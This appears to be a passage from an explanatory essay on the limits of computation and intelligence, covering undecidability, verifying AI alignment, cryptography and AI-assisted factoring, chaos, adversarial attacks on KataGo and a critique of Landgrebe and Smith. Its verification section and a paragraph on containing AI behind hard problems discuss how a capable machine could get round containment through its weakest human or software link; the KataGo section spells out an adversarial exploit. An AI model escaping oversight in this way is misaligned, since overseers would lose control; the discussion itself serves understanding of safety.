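This doesn't give brains an advantage over machines. A second program that assumes A is accurate can reach the same conclusion about G, and someone could write a program that does the opposite of whatever a particular mathematician predicts about it. The definitions are also strict, because A must never be wrong and a single puzzle like G disqualifies it. Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar limit for systems that give accurate probabilities instead of firm answers, but they accept that the result doesn't cover looser definitions, which could still be useful in practice.

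The theorem does not rule out deciding the question for a restricted set of programs. In 2024 an online collaboration settled it for all Turing machines with five states and two symbols that start on a blank tape, proving that every such machine that stops does so within 47,176,870 steps. But the standard axioms of mathematics are not enough to settle it for some machines that are not much larger. Mathematicians have built one with fewer than 750 states that runs forever if those axioms are consistent, and the axioms, if consistent, cannot prove that it does.

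Perfect play in chess on boards of every size is decidable, but computing it provably takes exponential time for people and machines alike. The theorem doesn't apply to a board of fixed size, and the computation is practical when there are few enough pieces. Programs have worked out perfect play for positions with up to seven pieces, including one win that takes 549 moves. With all 32 pieces on the board, Stockfish has to estimate which moves are best, as people do, and its estimates are better than theirs.

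### Checking that a program is safe

Turing's theorem also limits anyone who has to check software. For any program P, one can write a second program that runs P and deletes a hospital's records if P ever stops. The second program is safe exactly when P runs forever, so a checker that could always tell safe programs from unsafe ones would solve the halting problem. In 1953 Henry Rice generalised the argument to every property of what programs compute, except those that all programs have or none has.

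Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, applies such theorems to AI and concludes that no method of certifying arbitrary systems can be infallible, complete and fast all at once. A computer could in principle check one fixed, finite system by going through all its states, but in the worst case this is intractable. A system with only 300 bits of memory has 2^300 states, about 2 × 10^90. If the system can rewrite itself, no algorithm can always tell whether the next version will still be safe. On this account, using a more capable AI as supervisor doesn't help, because something would then have to check the supervisor.

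The theorems apply to a checker that must handle whatever program it receives. An engineer can instead reject every program that arrives without a proof of safety, since checking a proof is quick. In 2009, researchers in Australia proved that the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of code, does exactly what its specification requires. The proof took them about 20 person-years. AI systems that write millions of lines of Lean in days could greatly reduce that labor. Gumbau Mezquita calls methods like this "mandatory structural sacrifices", because the engineer will also reject some safe programs that lack a proof. That may be acceptable for a power station or a bank.

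Neural networks are harder to check because training produces no proof along with the network. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of a common type of network is NP-complete. They still verified properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 artificial neurons each. Large language models have billions of adjustable values, and nobody has defined "does not deceive its users" exactly enough to verify it.

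This limit constrains the people who oversee AI at least as much as AI itself. It would also make it hard for a machine to be certain that its successor would share its goals.

### Searching without clues

Suppose a safe has N possible combinations, only one of which opens it, and a wrong guess reveals only that it is wrong. A searcher gets the same answer every time until it succeeds, so it could choose its whole list of guesses in advance and do just as well. If every combination is equally likely, any searcher that never repeats a guess has a t/N chance of success within t guesses and needs (N + 1)/2 guesses on average, however intelligent it is.

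The table applies this to secret keys of three lengths. The last column is for a quantum computer running Lov Grover's 1996 search method, which finds one item among N in about (π/4)√N steps.

| Key length | Average guesses | Time at 10^18 guesses a second | Steps with Grover's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 bits | 3.6 × 10^16 | 0.04 seconds | 2 × 10^8 |
| 128 bits | 1.7 × 10^38 | 5 trillion years | 1.4 × 10^19 |
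| 256 bits | 5.8 × 10^76 | 2 × 10^51 years | 2.7 × 10^38 |

Theorists have proved that no quantum method for brute-force search can do fundamentally better than Grover's algorithm. Its steps must run one after another, so a hundred quantum computers working together finish only ten times sooner than one. At a million steps a second, a single machine would need about 460,000 years to find a 128-bit key.

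The way around this limit is to find a clue. Many people choose passwords that a guesser would try first, and some locks click when a wheel reaches the right number.

### Energy, speed and distance

Physics limits any computer, including a brain. In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit must release a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. A year later Hans Bremermann combined Einstein's formula for the energy in matter with quantum mechanics and estimated that a kilogram of matter can process at most about 10^50 bits a second.

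Present hardware is far from either limit. NVIDIA's H100, an AI processor from 2022, performs about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and uses 700 watts, or about 7 × 10^-13 joules per operation. That is enough energy to erase some 240 million bits at Landauer's minimum. Bremermann's limit would allow a kilogram of matter to work about 10^34 times as fast as the chip. If Moravec was right that a brain does the equivalent of 10^14 instructions a second, its 20 watts come to 2 × 10^-13 joules per instruction, in the same range as the chip's energy per operation.

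Machines will reach more practical limits sooner. Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that conventional silicon chips could become about 200 times more energy-efficient before they reach their own limit. Distance also limits speed, because light travels only ten centimetres during one cycle of a three-gigahertz processor. But light travels millions of times faster than nerve signals, so machines still have a large advantage over brains.

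Landauer's minimum applies only to erasing information, and in 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can in principle run without erasing anything. Bremermann's limit has no such exception, but it becomes a serious obstacle only for a machine that relies on blind search. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at that limit for the planet's 4.5-billion-year history, would process about 10^92 bits, too few to try every assignment for a Boolean formula with 310 variables. Solvers often settle industrial formulas with millions of variables within minutes because they don't have to try every assignment.

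### Chaos and waiting

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. A simple example is the rule that repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). An error in x doubles at each step on average, so an initial error of 10^-15 spoils the forecast after about 50 steps. Measuring x to twice as many digits would extend the forecast to about 100 steps, but using a faster computer would not extend it.

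Weather is hard to forecast because the smallest errors grow fastest. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that better measurements cannot extend a forecast beyond a certain limit. Most later researchers have put that limit at about two weeks for day-to-day weather.

Machine learning has improved forecasts within that horizon. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast produced ten-day forecasts in under a minute on a single machine and was more accurate than the leading conventional system on 90% of the quantities tested. Its successor GenCast, which forecasts a range of possible outcomes up to 15 days ahead, beat the leading conventional method on 97%.

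In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim used GraphCast to test the two-week limit on weather forecasting. They adjusted the starting conditions of past forecasts so that the results matched the weather that followed as closely as possible. This cut the error at ten days by 86% on average, and the forecasts kept some skill for more than 30 days. Real forecasters could not do this, because the adjustment uses weather that has not happened yet. Some of the gain came from compensating for GraphCast's faults, since the same starting conditions reduced the error of another AI model, Pangu-Weather, by 21% at most. Tobias Selz and George Craig had found in 2023 that Pangu-Weather fails to reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors, so models of this kind can make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. Two weeks may prove too low, but the experiment gives no reason to think that the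 limit can be extended indefinitely.

A superhuman forecaster would face this limit too. It could still give better probabilities, forecast averages such as next summer's rainfall, or prepare for several outcomes at once. Controlling a system is often easier than predicting it. For example, a thermostat can keep a room at a steady temperature without anyone having to forecast it.

Experiments take time for the related reason that information has to come from the world. Suppose a new drug cures 51% of patients and the old one 50%. A standard trial needs about 40,000 patients in each group to detect the difference reliably, and better statistics can't get the same evidence from a few hundred. If the question is how many patients survive for five years, a direct answer takes five years. A better researcher can choose more informative experiments, run many at once, or find an early sign that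 predicts the later result. These methods could save a lot of time, but how much depends on the subject.

### Encryption and other unproved barriers

Nobody has proved that any encryption method used on the internet is hard to break. RSA, which dates from 1977, relies on the difficulty of factoring. The owner of a key multiplies two large prime numbers, publishes the product and keeps the primes secret. The best known factoring method for ordinary computers takes time that grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential. Few theorists believe factoring is NP-hard, and in 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could factor numbers in polynomial time.

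AI has recently made short keys easier to attack. In September 2026 Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors, then factored RSA-896, a public challenge number 896 bits long. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) puts the work at ten days and about 30 processor-years, which implies about 1,100 processors. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) describes it as the second record in 16 days.

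Websites today typically use 2,048-bit RSA keys or elliptic curves, which rely on a different problem. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that a 2,048-bit number is 3.5 × 10^10 times harder to factor than RSA-896. On the same hardware, that would take a million processors about a million years.

In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found two weaknesses in 1,024-bit RSA, a key length that security standards have already retired. One makes it easier to forge a signature, and the other makes it easier to factor a key (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. One forgery takes four billion queries, and DeepMind cut the computation required by a factor of 3.5 (Antipov, 2026, *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*). If each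 query requires a device to sign one item, and the device signs 1,000 items a second, the forger needs 46 days of uninterrupted access.

The undisclosed discoveries may be more serious. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The statement names no algorithm and describes no immediate threat to the public, but both companies plan to replace the encryption on their own systems by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

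*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects unconfirmed guesses about what they found. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, infers from official guidance that it may be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that runs on ordinary computers. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one such curve, P-256, was "broken", but warned that cryptographers use the word differently from other people. They would call P-256 broken if an attack took 2^100 steps instead of the expected 2^128, even though a computer doing 10^18 steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to complete it.

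The replacements, known as post-quantum standards, rely on different mathematics. NIST (2026) says it remains confident in them after assessing Anthropic's published research on lattices, the mathematical structures behind several of the standards. Switching will take time because many organisations don't know which algorithms they use, and Basu and Sabin add that some will have to replace equipment.

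Unlike the proved barriers, these are conjectures based on the failure of human experts to solve a problem, so they are a more reliable guide to people's limits than to a machine's. Some may still hold. Cryptographers have many candidate problems to choose from, and the new standards have survived at least some attacks by the same AI systems.

If encryption is secure, nobody can learn to predict its output from examples. Noise can also make even a simple rule hard to learn. Gaussian elimination quickly finds a parity rule on 1,000 bits from about 1,000 examples, but it needs the labels to be correct. If one label in ten is wrong, a random set of 1,000 examples is free of errors only about once in 6 × 10^45 tries. Better methods exist, but all the known ones become impractical as the number of bits grows. People can't learn such rules from noisy examples either, and a machine that needed one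 would do better to find it some other way.

### Going round the mathematics

Attackers usually take the same approach to encryption. Adi Shamir, one of RSA's inventors, observed that cryptography is "typically bypassed, not penetrated". A thief who persuades an employee to reveal a password, or finds a fault in the software that stores a key, doesn't need to factor a large number.

An attacker can also recover a private key that was badly generated. Suppose two devices use poor random numbers and pick the same prime. One publishes 3,233, which is 61 × 53, and the other 4,331, which is 61 × 71. The difference between the two is 1,098. Dividing 3,233 by 1,098 leaves a remainder of 1,037, dividing 1,098 by 1,037 leaves 61, and 61 divides 1,037 exactly. The attacker has found the shared prime without factoring either number, and the method is also easy for a computer when the numbers have hundreds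 of digits. In 2012 Nadia Heninger and colleagues used it to recover the private keys of about 0.5% of the secure web servers they found on the internet.

Even a direct attack on RSA can avoid factoring. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* describes a technique, published in September 2026, that is practical against 1,024-bit keys and lowers the estimated security of longer keys in some uses. Factoring the key is enough to forge a signature, but nobody has shown that it is necessary.

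This weakens Keith Adams's plan to contain AI behind hard problems. The mathematics may hold, but containment would also depend on software, hardware and people, and a capable machine would look for the weakest of them. Such a machine could equally work for the defenders and find the faults first.

### Strong programs that fail on rare inputs

Some limits are known only from observed failures, not from a theorem or a law of physics. In November 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported that they had trained a program to beat KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any person. Amateurs easily beat the attacker, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength. It lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring, and KataGo does not respond until it is too late to save it. In early 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur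 on the team, learned the method and won 14 games out of 15 without help from a computer.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this type to its training. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defence, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a network of a different design. Some of the defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

KataGo learned from games against itself, in which such rings of stones almost never matter. Go has about 2 × 10^170 legal positions, so any program has to judge nearly all of them by their resemblance to others. This works well on average, but an opponent can look for positions where it fails and steer towards them every time.

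Unlike the other limits, this one binds machines more than people, at least in Go, where human players see the trap. People can be tricked too, but different people tend to have different weaknesses, while every copy of a program has the same ones. This partly offsets the advantage of being easy to copy. Nobody has proved that every strong player must have such flaws, and perfect noughts-and-crosses programs have none. A person or a different kind of program can watch for positions that look strange.

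### The claim that complex systems cannot be modelled

The mathematician and physician Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith propose a much more sweeping limit. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, October 2026) restates the thesis of their 2022 book that artificial general intelligence is impossible. They argue that computers can run only mathematical models, and that nobody can obtain an adequate model of a complex system such as a person living in a society. This is not an intractability argument, because they don't claim that computers are too slow. They are materialists, so they don't rely on a non-physical mind either.

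The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow the example of a gamble that isn't ergodic. In each round, a player's wealth grows by half or shrinks by 40%, with equal probability. The average wealth of all players rises by 5% a round. But one win and one loss multiply a player's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, the average wealth is 131 times the original stake, while the typical player has about 0.5% of the stake left.

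A learning program's results on past examples reliably predict how it will do on future ones only if both sets of examples come from the same source. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour is non-ergodic, so the future will always differ from the training data. One objection is that neural networks can approximate any continuous function, but Landgrebe and Smith reply that this doesn't guarantee that training will find the right one, or that a fixed function exists to be found. Another is that a computer could in principle simulate a brain, but they reply that nobody could measure the initial state of the brain's roughly 10^26 particles.

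The computer scientist William Rapaport had criticised the book's first edition in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). His main objection was that Landgrebe and Smith promise a mathematical impossibility, like that of solving the halting problem, but do not prove one. They show at most that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems. To rule out future methods, they cite the opinions of physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, but experts before Newton might have ruled out calculus in the same way.

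He also questioned whether a perfect model is necessary. Human drivers make mistakes, and a self-driving car only has to make fewer or less serious ones. Every model leaves things out, and a mind that tried to take in everything would be too overwhelmed to act.

The restatement does not remove this objection. Landgrebe and Smith now acknowledge that partial models exist, including language models that produce mostly correct syntax, but insist that the total behaviour of a complex system cannot be modelled. They also write that human brains respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation. Brains do this without a complete model of the world, so a machine's lack of one can't be what prevents it from doing the same.

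In Landgrebe and Smith's own gamble, a player who stakes only a quarter of their wealth in each round multiplies it by 1.125 after a win and by 0.9 after a loss, and so typically gains about 0.6% a round. The process is still non-ergodic, but a short calculation is enough to handle it. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems. But the atmosphere is a real complex system, and people still use forecasts that are imperfect and fail after two weeks to decide when to leave a coast before a hurricane.

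Much of the restatement is about flawed benchmarks. It cites an OpenAI audit that found material flaws in 59.4% of 138 problems from a popular coding test. Landgrebe and Smith concede that such flaws weaken the case for general intelligence in machines but are not evidence that it is impossible. They also predict that machines will fail to "cope with token sequences that are absent from their training material". The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was absent from all training material. They could answer that mathematics follows strict rules and is not a complex system in their sense, which would narrow the prediction to open-ended human affairs. Epoch AI's trials on its own work suggest that machines are weaker there today, but that is a poor basis for a claim about every future machine.
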